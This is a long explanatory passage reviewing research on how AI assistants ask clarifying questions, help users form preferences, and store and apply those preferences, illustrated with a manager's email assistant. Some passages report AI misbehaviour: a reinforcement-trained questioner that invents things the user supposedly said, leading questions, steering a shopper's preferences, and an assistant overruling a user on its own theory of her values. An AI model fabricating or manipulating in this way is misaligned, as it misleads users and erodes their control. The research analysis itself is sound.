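The order of questions affects a person's comfort as well as the result. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a small model to start with general questions. They took written profiles of people's taste in films and removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific. The model then learned to ask questions that would restore the pieces in reverse order, so it asked about genre before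 directors.

The model could ask a simulated user at most ten questions. Training raised its scores on two measures of how closely the wording of the reconstructed profile matched the original, from 0.40 to 0.68 on one and from 0.28 to 0.49 on the other. Both measures count words, so they don't show whether the extra details would lead to better film recommendations, and a detail that changes no recommendation has no value of information.

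### A limited number of questions

Pranav M R and colleagues studied what to ask when a user may stop answering at any point. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. They then trained a small language model that could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded it based on the share of hidden details in its final description.

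When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without questions, the trained and untrained models recovered similar shares, 13.6 and 14.8 percent, so the gain came from better questions, not better guessing. But when the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered less.

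The team then ran a preregistered study with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. They did this three times with the trained model and three times with the untrained one. They answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. The trained model's images were also slightly closer to the originals, but the study did not establish that participants liked them better.

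The trained model asked fewer questions, but the whole exchange was longer, averaging 267 words instead of 195. Its questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer. The manager might prefer three careful questions to five quick ones if each interruption breaks her concentration, but she might prefer the five if she is answering on a phone.

An assistant could also send all its questions in one message. That would interrupt her only once, but the assistant couldn't use her first answer to choose its second question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found on two benchmarks that the same number of questions often worked better when models spread them over more turns. On a third, models that could ask about only one variable per turn often stopped too early and guessed. It is therefore better to ask questions in sequence when they depend on one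 another, while unrelated ones can share a message.

### How questions go wrong

The simplest mistake is to ask too much, since an assistant that asks about every email saves the manager no time. In Dong and colleagues' tests, agents allowed a fixed number of questions did better as that number rose, up to a point, then did worse as the burden of asking outweighed what they learned. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when models ask for clarification, penalises redundant questions and records how often it must force a final answer because the model reached the limit without giving one.

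Another mistake is to ask about whatever is easy to ask. In tests by Bose and colleagues, CollabLLM, a language model trained for general conversation, changed its next question in response to different answers in 28 to 44 percent of cases. This made it seem attentive, but it kept to general topics such as the user's background and scored only 20 to 26 on their scale. By contrast, the model trained by reinforcement learning often ignored the answers. In one medical task, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. Each user answered four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference.

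The form of a question matters too. Yes-or-no questions did best in Li and colleagues' study, but Pranav M R and colleagues' model appeared to use fewer of them after training. The tasks may explain the difference. A yes-or-no question can test a rule the model has already generated, such as whether an email address may contain a plus sign. But the model needs a more open question to find out what is in the corner of a photograph, so that people can mention something outside its existing guesses.

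Answers to leading questions are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the assistant puts the probability that the manager likes short mail at 0.43, as it did after her first edit, and asks, "Shall I keep your emails short, as usual?" If she would say yes 90 percent of the time when she likes short mail and 80 percent of the time when she doesn't care, her yes raises the probability only to 0.46. An assistant that took her answer at face value would treat the matter as settled. The assistant would learn more by showing her a long draft and a short one and asking which she prefers.

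Training can encourage leading questions. When Bose and colleagues gave the model trained by reinforcement learning a simulated user who elaborated on each answer, the model began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them. A busy manager might also go along if her assistant wrote, "You mentioned that you prefer to handle this supplier yourself," because she could easily assume she had said so and forgotten.

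People may also answer only because the assistant requires it. If the manager must choose between "formal" and "friendly" before the assistant will continue, she will choose one, even if she has no view yet. Dong and colleagues restrict the agent to questions with a fixed set of answers, which makes the calculation possible but increases this risk. The assistant can reduce the risk by offering "no preference" as an answer and not storing a preference when she picks it.

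Even a good question can have a drawback that the formula leaves out. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each participant received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one.

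The participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the answers, asked for fewer changes and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. In one scenario, a new door lock had to be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves. If they asked for an installer, a faulty answer could book one after the deadline. Participants may have been less inclined to check the rest because the assistant had taken their preference into account.

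This loss should count against asking. Suppose one reply in 20 contains a mistake that would cost the manager 40, and she normally catches 80 percent of such mistakes but only 60 percent after answering a question. Asking then adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.4, on top of the interruption. The assistant could reduce this loss by listing her stated requirements next to the draft and showing how the draft meets each one. Zheng and colleagues' participants made decisions in invented scenarios, so they may have checked less carefully than they would have with their own money. That does not explain the difference between the two groups, since both faced the same scenarios.

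### What simulated users leave out

Training a model to ask questions takes thousands of conversations, far more than researchers could hold with people, so they use simulated users. But the questioner's score then depends partly on how well the simulated user answers. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that the same questioner scored higher when they replaced a general-purpose simulated user with one trained for the task, because the trained one found the answer in the profile more often.

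Li and colleagues tested whether simulated users could replace their participants. Using invented personas, they could predict fairly well which methods would work best for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. They suggest that a short description of someone's ethical outlook may miss too much of how people reason about right and wrong.

Pranav M R and colleagues' simulations also mispredicted how many questions people would answer. When the model could decide how much to ask, simulated users answered more questions from the trained model than from the untrained one, which rarely asked any, but people answered fewer from the trained model than from the untrained one. Unlike in the simulations, the assistant in the human study always had another question ready, and only the participant could end the exchange. But the simulated users also lost patience at random times,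 whereas the researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

Simulated users can't show the effect that Zheng and colleagues found either, unless somebody programs them to check the assistant's work and to check it less after answering questions. Their preferences are also unusually definite, because each answer comes from a complete profile and will be the same tomorrow. Even the people in Pranav M R and colleagues' study could look at the photograph throughout, but the manager has nothing like that to consult when her assistant asks whether to accept a client's lunch invitation.

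## Helping people form preferences they do not yet have

The manager still has no view on whether her assistant should accept clients' lunch invitations. Before she can answer a question about this, she needs to know more, such as how a long lunch would affect the rest of her day.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that most AI agents, and most tests of them, assume an expert user who can state a preference about anything when asked. Their counterexample is an inexperienced hiker buying boots. She can give her size and budget, but she can't say what lug depth (the depth of the tread on the sole) she wants if she has never heard of it. They propose a model of such users, called COPREF (short for "co-constructed preferences"), and a benchmark that uses it.

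### Questions, examples and explanations

In COPREF, each user has a preference state, which is the set of features she has formed a preference about. An expert's set contains every relevant feature from the start, while any other user's set starts with a few and grows as the agent helps her learn about more features. At the end of the conversation, the user judges the agent's recommendations only by the features in her set.

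How the agent must add a feature depends on what the user needs to judge it. Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from information economics. Price is usually a search feature, because a buyer knows her budget and the agent only has to ask. The neckline of a sweater may be an experience feature, which she can judge after seeing a few examples. The choice between viscose and lyocell is a credence feature for most people. The fabrics may look much the same in a photograph, so the buyer needs an explanation of how they differ.

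The same categories can be applied to the manager's lunch invitations.

| Kind of feature | Help it needs | Buying a sweater | Accepting client lunches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price | How long she can be away from her desk |
| Experience | Examples | Neckline | Whether a day with a two-hour lunch feels too full |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell | Whether she minds declaring the meal under the firm's rules on gifts |

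Examples and explanations can also reveal a search feature, since the user already knows what she wants. But in the model, asking a question never adds an experience or credence feature, however well the agent words it.

A small preference state also makes it harder to choose. Suppose the agent recommends two pairs of boots that match everything in the hiker's set but differ in width. If she doesn't know that boots come in different widths, she can only guess between them, even though one pair would hurt her feet.

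### The sweater study

To check the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or say they didn't care, which made it a search feature for that person; ask for examples, which made it an experience feature; or ask for an explanation, which made it a credence feature.

Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44 percent asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after asking for examples and 75 percent of the time after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. Requests for explanations were concentrated on a few features, such as shoulder style.

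Although the study is small, it is decent evidence that people often can't answer a plain question about something as familiar as a sweater. It is much weaker evidence that the help worked. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference and didn't check whether participants would give the same answer a week later or choose a sweater that matched it. They also had no baseline for the 85 and 75 percent, because they didn't ask anyone the question a second time without help.

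The study also can't show that each kind of feature needs its own kind of help, because participants chose the help they received. Someone who asked for examples might have done just as well with an explanation. Participants may also have made up some of their quick answers on the spot. The researchers recruited them by word of mouth, and most were young.

### Shopping with a user who is still learning

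The benchmark, COSHOP, uses three catalogues: 37,570 fashion items from H&M, 26,637 films from MovieLens and 39,050 books from Goodreads. Each catalogue has 100 simulated users who stand in for real customers. Each user's hidden target is an item that the real customer recently bought, watched or read, and the target's features are the user's preferences. Users start out aware of about two to four of these preferences on average.

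The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, and can search the catalogue and show her items as they talk. It then searches more thoroughly and writes a report recommending five items, and she picks one. Team accuracy is the share of runs in which she picks the target, so a run succeeds only if the agent finds the item and the user recognises it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 percent accuracy when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent with COPREF users. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0 percent with users who could answer any question and 27.7 percent with users who also needed examples and explanations. None of the five models exceeded 56 percent in any catalogue, and the best score for books was 20 percent. All five models predate the paper, which appeared in June 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

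GPT-5.2 included the target among its five fashion items in 65 percent of runs, but users picked it in only 56 percent. Saracay and colleagues attribute such gaps to two failures. The agents' reports left out or misdescribed features that users cared about, and users had learned too little to tell the items apart. No model helped users form more than 54 percent of their possible preferences in any catalogue. Users given complete descriptions and a full set of preferences picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first.

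Although their instructions summarised the three categories, the models asked questions and showed items without explaining technical features. As a result, no user formed a preference about a credence feature. The scoring may be partly responsible, because it counted a passage as an explanation only if the passage spent at least a paragraph on one feature, so two clear sentences about lyocell would not have counted.

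Models also wasted turns. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said, and it ended 37 percent of conversations after two turns. In 35 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and the model only repeated features the user already knew. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 36 to 46 percent when full catalogue entries replaced the models' descriptions of items. An assistant that shows the manager two possible weeks should therefore point out things she hasn't asked about, such as the travel time to the restaurant.

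The benchmark's way of sorting features is questionable, though. It relies on past purchases and computes a score for each feature:

score = log₂(share of the catalogue with the target's value ÷ share of the user's purchases with that value)

A feature is a search feature if its score is below −1, a credence feature if its score is 1 or more, and an experience feature otherwise. Suppose the target feature is wool, which makes up 10 percent of the catalogue. If 30 percent of a customer's past purchases were wool, the score is about −1.6, so the agent only needs to ask about fabric. At 12 percent, the score is −0.3 and the customer needs examples. At 4 percent, it is 1.3 and she needs an explanation.

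This measures how typical the target is of her purchases, which is a poor guide to what she understands. Price was a search feature for only 14 of the 100 fashion customers, and the author's name was a credence feature for all 100 readers. A reader might want to hear about an unfamiliar author, but she already knows what an author is. The language model that matched agents' questions to features also introduced error, because it was right only 74 percent of the time.

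### Training a model to offer options

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) trains models to help people who don't yet know what they want. Its simulated users have preferences arranged from general to specific. For example, a user who knows she wants a poem about an animal might realise that she wants it to be about a pet, and then that she wants it to be about a cat. She can talk only about preferences she has already realised, so she answers "What kind of pet?" vaguely. A direct question about cats, or a draft with a cat in it, lets her recognise the preference.

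Unlike COPREF, this model allows for near misses. Drafts about other pets can gradually lead the user to the cat by showing her what she doesn't want. During training, the model earned one point for each preference it helped a user discover and lost up to one point for a long reply.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In simulated creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen scored 45.2 percent on their measure of discovered preferences, compared with 39.0 percent for the original model when prompted to help users discover what they want. The same prompt lowered Llama's scores because Llama mostly asked questions that users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options.

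They then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original and 72 percent for the original with the prompt. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between 84 and 80 percent is one person. The trained version reached high ratings earlier in the conversation, and some participants felt it anticipated what they wanted. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it removed an idea they had asked it to adjust.

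### Reflecting on examples

A value such as respect is harder to inspect than the things shoppers and writers choose between. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a system designed to help people work out what they mean by such a value. In the main example, software agents pick apples on a grid of four orchards, each with its own owner. The user wants one agent to behave respectfully towards its neighbours.

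The system works as follows.

1. It sorts more than 1,000 recordings of the agent into groups of similar behaviour and shows the user one from each group. She explains in a few sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
2. A language model guesses what her judgements depend on and suggests other considerations. It might guess that she cares about agents staying in their own orchards, then ask whether picking up litter or stealing apples matters too.
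3. She corrects the guess and responds to the suggestions. If they change her mind, she can judge the first recordings again.
4. The system shows her the recording it is least sure about, and repeats this until its uncertainty is low enough.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour, which makes it the reward function for training an agent.

The system calculates uncertainty as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. The user therefore spends their effort on the borderline cases.

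A later paper, *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), reports two studies comparing the full system with one that selected examples in the same way and collected explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. In the first study, 21 people defined respect in the orchards. The full system predicted their later judgements with 68 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for the comparison system, on a measure that gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the figures were 65 and 53 percent.

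As a second comparison, simple neural networks were trained on 30 of each person's judgements. Their accuracy was 59 percent for respect and 79 percent for the car, and the car result was well above the reflective system's. The dialogue about the car took participants about 18 minutes. They judged 50 cases in 12 minutes, so at that pace they could have judged 30 in about seven. For the car, labelling was therefore both quicker and more accurate. The dialogue was more useful for respect, which participants defined in very different ways. A network trained on everyone's judgements of respect together did no better than chance.

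In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect, as one would expect if they were still forming it. But participants judged the test cases only after the dialogue, so the reflective system may have done better either because the dialogue helped people express a view they already had or because it gave them a view that they then applied to the test cases. Judgements from before the dialogue would have helped to separate the two explanations. Only seven of 21 participants in the first study and one of nine in the second reconsidered their initial judgements when they had the chance.

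If the assistant asks the manager whether she has considered how declining lunch might look to a client, she may start to care about the client's impression. It then becomes hard to tell whether the assistant is helping her form a preference or influencing which one she forms.

### A target that exists from the start

COPREF assumes that one suitable question, example or explanation is enough to form a preference, and that the preference never lapses. Real people may look at examples, realise that they need an explanation, and later change their minds. Some preferences also form only once a task is under way. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions and argue that they make simulated users easier to work with, which makes the models' failures more telling. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of their 75 conversations with people. This supports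 the assumption that preferences last through a writing session of about 15 minutes, but not through a year of working with an assistant.

A more serious problem is that every simulated shopper has a target item from the start. Her preferences are the features of that item, so she ends up wanting the same things whichever examples the agent shows her first. This is closer to Plott's view that people discover stable preferences than to the view that they construct them. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that they model discovery rather than construction, and COPREF also models discovery, despite its name.

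A benchmark like this cannot detect an agent steering a shopper's preferences. If an agent shows only expensive sweaters until $80 seems reasonable, a real shopper might raise her budget, but a simulated one whose target sweater costs under $20 will still want to pay under $20.

The benchmark can also count a good recommendation as a failure. Only the hidden target, one of 37,570 fashion items, is correct, even if the shopper would have been just as happy with another. The real customer bought that item without the agent's advice and might have chosen something better with help. In this respect the benchmark is harder than real shopping, so a team accuracy of 27.6 percent doesn't mean that most customers would be unhappy with what they bought.

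COSHOP tests whether agents provide information that people need both to discover preferences and to construct them. A shopper who has never heard of lyocell, for example, cannot arrive at a preference about it until someone tells her what it is. Agents' low scores on the benchmark show that they often fail to provide such information, but even a high score would not show that an agent can help people construct preferences well.

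Testing preference construction would require real people, with no predefined correct preferences to compare their answers against. Researchers could randomly vary which examples participants see first, then compare the preferences they end up with. If the order makes no difference, participants probably already had preferences to discover. If it does, researchers would need another measure of success, such as whether people are still satisfied weeks later, which Wilson, Lisle and colleagues used in their study of posters.

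## How learned expectations are stored, and what each format loses

After a few months of edits and answers, the manager's assistant has learned a fair amount about how she writes email. She keeps messages to her boss short, she is warm with clients she has known for years, and she prefers to discuss disputed prices by phone. How the assistant stores this information determines what it can do with it later and whether she can check it.

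### One set of habits in five formats

| Format | What the assistant would store |
|---|---|
| Reward function | A score for each draft, such as 2 × brevity + 3 × warmth |
| Written profile | "She is brief, above all with her boss, and warm with old clients." |
| Rules | If the boss is a recipient, write at most 80 words. If the message is about a disputed price, suggest a call. |
| Past cases | Thirty of its own drafts, with her edited versions and the recipients |
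| Model weights | Numbers inside the model, which training has adjusted until its drafts resemble hers |

Suppose a user's old client complains about a late delivery and copies in the user's boss. The user's habits of writing warmly and keeping emails to a few lines now conflict, because a warm apology takes more space.

A reward function resolves the conflict by adding weighted scores. Suppose brevity and warmth are each scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 2 and 3. A three-line reply with 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for warmth scores 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.4. A longer apology with 0.3 and 0.8 scores 3.0, so the assistant chooses the apology. The same function can rank drafts on subjects she has never written about, as long as the assistant can measure their brevity and warmth. Correcting it is harder because the weights apply to every message. If she finds the apology too long for her boss and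 raises the weight on brevity, her mail to everyone gets shorter. To make an exception, somebody has to add a term for messages her boss will see.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out two things that the usual reward function can't express well. It adds up scores for individual moments, so it can't represent the manager's wish to keep a promise unless its description of the present moment records that she made one. It also gives every draft a single number, which forces a ranking. The manager may find one draft better for the client and another better for her boss, and be unable to say which is better overall. A utility function that scores whole sequences of events can handle the promise, but it still has to rank the two drafts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping separate scores for separate values, so that the software can recognise a hard choice and leave it to the manager.

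A user can read a written profile of her preferences in seconds and fix a mistake by changing a sentence. But if the profile describes one habit for clients and another for her boss, the language model has to guess which to follow when both are on the message, based on what it knows about offices. That knowledge also lets it apply "warm with old clients" to a card for a client's retirement. However, "brief" could mean 40 words or 100, and the profile omits anything that neither she nor the assistant could put into words.

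Rules are more exact, and software outside the model can enforce some of them, so they suit limits on authority. If the manager must approve every reply before it goes to a client, she doesn't want the assistant to weigh that requirement against anything else. Rules work less well for tone. The 80-word limit would make the apology curt unless she also says which rule takes priority, and the assistant has no guidance for an email that no rule covers.

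An assistant that stores past cases keeps exceptions that nobody has described. If a user once sent a client a long apology with her boss copied in, the assistant can find it and write something similar. She can read every stored case, but she can't see what the assistant will take from it. It might copy the apology's length when what mattered was how angry the client was. Hurried replies are stored too, so a two-line reply she typed in a taxi counts as much as one she worked on for an hour, unless somebody deletes it.

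Changing the model's weights can capture patterns that the other formats miss, including implicit norms. But the manager can't read the weights or remove one habit from them. She can only supply more training examples, which may also change other behaviour. The model resolves conflicts in whatever way its training made most likely, and nobody can look up the reason.

Practical systems often combine formats. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, store each preference as a card with a condition and an action, such as including type hints when writing code. For each user, their system also keeps two lists of 256 numbers, one that persists and one that starts again at zero in every session. It chooses cards for a request by calculating:

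score = relevance of the card to the request + match between the card and the user's numbers

The highest-scoring cards go into the model's prompt. Cards that seem to apply everywhere, such as one about always answering in Chinese, are included regardless of score. The system then adjusts the scores based on the user's next message. "Thanks" counts in favour of the cards it has just used and "redo" counts against them, so a manager who thanks everyone out of politeness would mislead it. In tests with simulated users, the system completed about as many maths and coding tasks as a strong competitor and required less effort from the users.

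A person could edit the cards in such a system, but not the numbers that help determine which cards it uses. Many cards would also be wrong. The small model that writes them found 97.5 percent of the preferences in a test set, but only 37.7 percent of what it extracted matched the labels. Hao and colleagues accept this because later steps filter out irrelevant cards, but a manager checking the list would still find more false entries than true ones.

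### What written criteria leave out

Profiles and rules can contain only what somebody has managed to write down. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what this leaves out. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them from seven fields: code, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgements, for example by accepting papers for a conference or upvoting stories on Reddit. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are mostly totals, such as likes on a post.

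They used this material to build 42 tasks in which a model predicts people's judgement from the text. They compared three kinds of predictor.

- Programs check what a computer can verify, such as whether code passes its tests or how long a text is.
- Written criteria add what a language model can judge from a description. One criterion for stories is whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. Another model learns how much weight to give each criterion.
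- A trained model reads the text itself, usually together with the criterion scores, and learns directly from the outcomes.

Each predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The part of people's shared judgement that written criteria capture is:

articulated share = (score of written criteria − 0.5) ÷ (score of trained model − 0.5)

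For upvotes on stories, programs scored 0.609, written criteria 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. Subtracting 0.5 from the last two scores gives an articulated share of 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or 57 percent. The remaining 43 percent is the articulability gap.

Some of that gap could exist only because nobody thought of the right criteria. Language models had proposed criteria from examples, in several rounds on some tasks. To estimate the value of criteria that never came up, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen:

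value still to be found ≤ gain from the search × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

Here μ is the share of proposals in the last round that were new. For upvotes on jokes, the search had raised the score of written criteria by 0.032, to 0.721, and 40 percent of the last proposals were new. Criteria not yet found should add at most 0.032 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.021. The trained model led by 0.039, so a gap would remain even if the search found them all. For the BBC's list of most-read articles, the gain was 0.041 and 61 percent of the last proposals were new, which gives a limit of 0.064. The trained model led by 0.045, so undiscovered criteria could account for the whole gap. Spangher and colleagues treat this gap and three others as unresolved.

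The estimate assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. This was tested by cutting finished searches short and comparing the limit at that point with what later rounds had added. After one round of the BBC search, later rounds added 0.018, above the limit of 0.007, so the estimate failed. It held from the third round on.

The paper's percentages are confusing at first. Its introduction says that criteria can articulate at least 85 percent of preference in code and mathematics, but also that the gaps there reach 28 and 26 percent. The 85 percent refers to averages for whole fields and the gaps to single tasks. Calculating the share for each task from the paper's scores gives these figures:

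| Field | Average articulated share | Range of gaps across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 89% | 0–28% |
| Mathematics | 88% | 5–26% |
| Law and policy | 86% | 12–15% |
| Journalism | 85% | 5–32% |
| Humour | 83% | 4–32% |
| Fiction | 67% | 0–73% |
| Academic research | 61% | 36–42% |

Only 28 of the 42 tasks had a usable trained model, so each field's average covers just two to five tasks. The 73 percent figure comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit communities. It overstates the gap because Spangher and colleagues applied one set of criteria to communities with different rules. Criteria did much better within a single community.

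A trained model can also gain an advantage from features unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when somebody posted a joke. When Spangher and colleagues removed everything in the trained model's scores that such features could predict, it stayed ahead of written criteria on only three of 13 tasks. On one of those, comments on proposed regulations, the difference was within the noise. They call the other ten results uninformative because the correction also removes real quality. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. That is a fair point, but the gap clearly survived the strictest test only for upvotes on stories and citations of papers.

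The gap did persist in several other checks. Combining the grades of seven language models improved the written criteria by at most 0.005 on the two tasks where the team tried it, and more elaborate ways of weighing the criteria made almost no difference. Gaps were smaller when experts picked a few winners than when crowds voted, and they tended to grow with the number of people judging. Spangher and colleagues connect this pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that a group can hold knowledge in shared norms that change too often to write down. The correlation fits that idea, but crowds and experts also judged different kinds of text for different purposes, which could explain the pattern too.

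The gap between the trained model and written criteria affects which stories are chosen. For 523 story prompts where readers had upvoted some stories and not others, the trained model's first choice was an upvoted story 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for written criteria and 54.2 percent expected from choosing at random.

Spangher and colleagues also conclude that optimising for stated criteria loses unstated preference. They mixed stories written by language models with human ones, then ranked them by the written criteria and, separately, by the trained model. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top-ranked story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the trained model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 402 prompts, the trained model's top-ranked story was about 26 percentage points above average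 on the written criteria, somewhat more than the roughly 22 points above average that the criteria's top-ranked story reached with the trained model.

This is weak support for the conclusion. A similar difference appeared for jokes, but not for answers to mathematics questions. No person judged the generated stories, and the team didn't train any model to satisfy the criteria, which is what optimising usually means. The trained model also ranked the outputs that best met the criteria well above average, so selecting by the criteria kept much of what that model scores highly.

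Spangher and colleagues say they have not proved that the gap is tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations, but one they didn't consider could still be right. Language models proposed or refined the criteria and did all the grading, and no expert wrote criteria for the study. The gap therefore shows what this procedure failed to put into words, some of which a good editor might have captured.

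The trained model's advantage over written criteria was also measured on the shared judgement of many people, which the model learned from thousands of examples. On two tasks about answers to technical questions, the corrected advantage disappeared when the model had only an eighth of the training data, or roughly 2,400 examples, and the manager has only thirty edited emails. A model trained on a whole firm's mail might learn the firm's unwritten sense of tone, but for one person's habits, a written profile with her edits attached may lose little that training would have kept.

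### Storing preferences or the reasons behind them

All five formats can record that the manager prefers short emails to her boss without recording why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the reason is the most important part. They hold that people construct preferences from values, norms and other reasons, so a preference is evidence of those reasons but a poor substitute for them.

Suppose a user keeps emails to her boss short because he reads them on his phone between meetings. When he takes a week off to study next year's budget, he will want more detail, and she will want to give it to him. But if she keeps them short because he once used a careless remark against her, adding detail would be a mistake even that week. Both reasons lead to the same edits and the same stored preference, but she would want a different budget email in each case.

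Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preference" a thin concept, because it says only that one option is better than another. Concepts such as helpfulness, honesty and respect are thick, meaning that they describe something as well as evaluate it. They propose modelling a decision in three steps:

1. Evaluate. Separate procedures judge the draft to her boss for respect, clarity and candour.
2. Commensurate. The person weighs these judgements against each other in the particular situation, and may be unable to rank some of the drafts.
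3. Decide. She acts on whatever ranking results.

An assistant that stored the separate judgements behind a user's ranking could work out what a new situation changes. If it stored only the final ranking, it would have to assume that she always weighs those judgements the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference may be bad to act on, however accurately the assistant has learned it. Suppose a user regularly tells clients that an order has shipped when it hasn't. An assistant that matches preferences will learn to write such messages. Theories of preference satisfaction provide no criteria for which preferences are acceptable, so the researchers would instead align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant. The people affected would have to negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant would still pay attention to the user's preferences, but they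 would no longer be its ultimate target.

The best defence of storing preferences is that the assistant has better evidence for them than for the reasons behind them. It saw the manager shorten the emails, but it can only guess why. Asking her may not help much, given Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people sincerely give wrong reasons for their choices. A wrong reason also does more damage than a narrow preference, because the assistant will apply it more widely. If it concludes that she is brief out of respect for busy people, it may start sending curt replies to every senior client. The manager is also entitled to revise a preference without justifying it, and an assistant that acts on its own theory of her values could overrule what she asked for.

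Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward and utility functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They also accept learning a reward in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Most routine email fits that description, so a stored preference works well as long as the assistant is handling the kinds of message it learned from.

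Reasons become more useful when the situation is new. The assistant could store "short emails to her boss" as the preference, keep the edits that support it, and mark "he reads on his phone" as a guess at the reason. It could then follow the preference in ordinary weeks and, when the budget email comes up, ask her whether he will want more detail this time. No record of the user's preferences could answer the objection about the shipping messages, which concerns what the assistant should be willing to do for her.

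### Why a stored preference may go unused

An assistant can store a preference correctly and still fail to follow it when writing an email. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents *RealPref*, a benchmark that tests whether models act on preferences that came up earlier in a long history of conversations. It has 100 invented users with 13 preferences each. Ten of each user's preferences appear in the conversations, and the other three can be inferred from them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for ethical reasons probably also wants eco-friendly cleaning products.

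The users state each preference directly, mention it during a longer conversation, hint at it through a metaphor or a complaint, or reveal it gradually by describing experiences over several conversations. The researchers then add unrelated conversations to lengthen the history, up to about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Finally, the user asks a question whose best answer depends on the preference.

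Seven models took the test, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Performance fell as the history grew longer and as users became less explicit, most clearly for GPT-5 and its smaller version, which had done best to begin with. Models also did worse when the unrelated conversations came after the preference instead of around it, even with the total length fixed at about 142,000 tokens. A correction the manager made in March might therefore have less effect by September just because so much mail has arrived since.

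The remedies suggest why models failed. At 142,000 tokens, adding one sentence that told GPT-5 to consider the user's past preferences helped about as much as finding the relevant passages for it. The model could evidently find the preferences but didn't use them without a reminder. At 247,000 tokens, finding the passages for it worked best, which suggests that it could no longer locate them reliably. An assistant may need a reminder in the first case and a search in the second, though the manager would see the same unsuitable email in both.

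Models also did worse on preferences they had to infer than on those in the conversations. A reminder helped with these too, but GPT-5 with a reminder still scored lower on inferred preferences than GPT-5 without one did on those in the conversations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument predicts this difficulty, because applying a preference to a new subject requires some idea of the reason for it.

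Models scored well when choosing among four answers, but closer to chance when judging whether a single answer suited the user. Guo and colleagues suspect that, in the four-answer test, the models had often picked the answer that differed from the other three. If a user dislikes seafood and three of four suggested restaurants serve it, a model can pick out the fourth without any information about the user.

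These results come from single runs with invented users, and another language model graded the open-ended answers. Developers have since released stronger models than most of those tested. Part of the grade also depended on whether the answer mentioned the preference, which makes sense for a restaurant recommendation but not for email. A good assistant would write the manager's boss a short message without telling him that she likes to keep such messages short.

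### What users can see and delete

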